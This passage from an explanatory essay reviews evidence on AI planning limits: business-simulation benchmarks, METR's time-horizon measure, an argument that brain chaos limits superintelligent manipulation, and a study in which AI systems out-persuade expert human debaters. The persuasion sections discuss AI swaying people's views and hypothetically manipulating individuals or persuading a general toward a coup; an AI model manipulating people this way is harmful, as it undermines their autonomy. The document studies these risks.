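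*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) had six AI-run firms negotiate and trade coffee for 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra. In AutoVend, the same Claude model had finished fourth out of five and made little more than a third of the simple rule's profit, so success in one simulated business is a poor guide to success in another. Contests between AI systems also don't measure how well people would have done.

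### Long tasks and distant futures

A widely quoted measure of AI progress, the 50% time horizon, may not show that AI systems are learning to plan further ahead. The research organisation METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

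METR fits a curve to each system's successes and failures. In a simplified version, a system with a time horizon of h hours completes a task that takes people t hours with probability

h ÷ (h + t).

With a horizon of 16 hours, the system would complete 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, in hours, not how far ahead an AI system can forecast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks are also well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. A programmer who spends two days fixing a complicated fault can run the program after each change to see whether it works, and she doesn't need to know next year's interest rates. Someone can write down a forecast of the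 oil price in 2040 in a minute, but nobody can check it until then.

Longer time horizons may still help a planner. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. The failing shopkeepers lacked both. But METR found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and running most businesses is messier than completing a software test.

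### Chaotic brains and persuasion

AI Impacts argues that chaos makes it impossible for a superintelligence to find the remark in the first section's story by testing thousands of remarks on a simulation of the listener's brain. For any behaviour that depends on chaotic activity in the brain, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. The simulation might then predict behaviour less well than ordinary rules of thumb about people, just as a detailed weather simulation eventually does worse than historical averages. AI Impacts concludes that people may be harder to manipulate than some writers fear.

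The argument is tentative. Neurons behave chaotically only in some conditions, and researchers can rarely distinguish chaos from noise in recordings of a whole brain. AI Impacts suggested checking how well the most skilled human manipulators can brainwash people, but had not done so.

Experiments on persuasion provide a more direct test. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person. The table compares the change in their ratings with the change after a non-political chat.

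| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's additional effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Many later practised against the AI that had beaten them, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction is about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, and changing someone's view of a policy does not test it.

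In the political experiments, the researchers told the AI systems to persuade everyone in the same basic way, by providing a lot of relevant information, so the systems did not need to simulate anyone's brain. The systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true.

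A persuader also gets feedback. It can answer an objection in its next message, so it only has to anticipate one reply at a time. It can also succeed on average without knowing whom it will convince. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. At that rate, a campaign that had such conversations with 10,000 opponents could expect to win over about 4,800 of them.

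AI Impacts could accept much of this, because it had suggested that simulating people is probably not the best way to persuade them and guessed that even the best persuasion might have fairly modest effects. A change of about 13 points out of 100 is far from control over someone's mind. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the human effect was no longer detectable. A planner that needed lasting support would have to keep talking to people or get them to act at once. The experiments also involved strangers, text and small stakes, so they do not show that AI could persuade a general to stage a coup.

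### Where uncertainty has reduced the machines' lead

AI systems have overtaken people in games with fixed rules, even those that involve chance, hidden information and bluffing. AI can also persuade more people than experts can, even though individuals are unpredictable. In both cases the system gets quick feedback on each move or message, and small advantages add up over many hands or conversations.

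Uncertainty about real events has reduced AI systems' lead much more. AI forecasters have roughly matched the best human forecasters on questions about the next few months but have not clearly beaten them, and AI weather models have improved far more in speed than in how far ahead they can predict. The losses in Project Vend show that people who are free to invent new tricks can also defeat a system that would cope well with random demand.

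The business simulations do not add to the evidence for limits on prediction. The beginners in MerchantBench faced the same kind of uncertain market as the AI agents and earned nearly four times as much as the best agent, so uncertainty did not prevent better results. Developers may also be able to fix the agents' incoherence. GPT-6.1 Sol beat AutoVend's simple rule in all three of its runs, although it still could not predict each day's demand. No people ran the AutoVend machines for comparison, and none of these experiments tested a plan that takes years to carry out in the real world.
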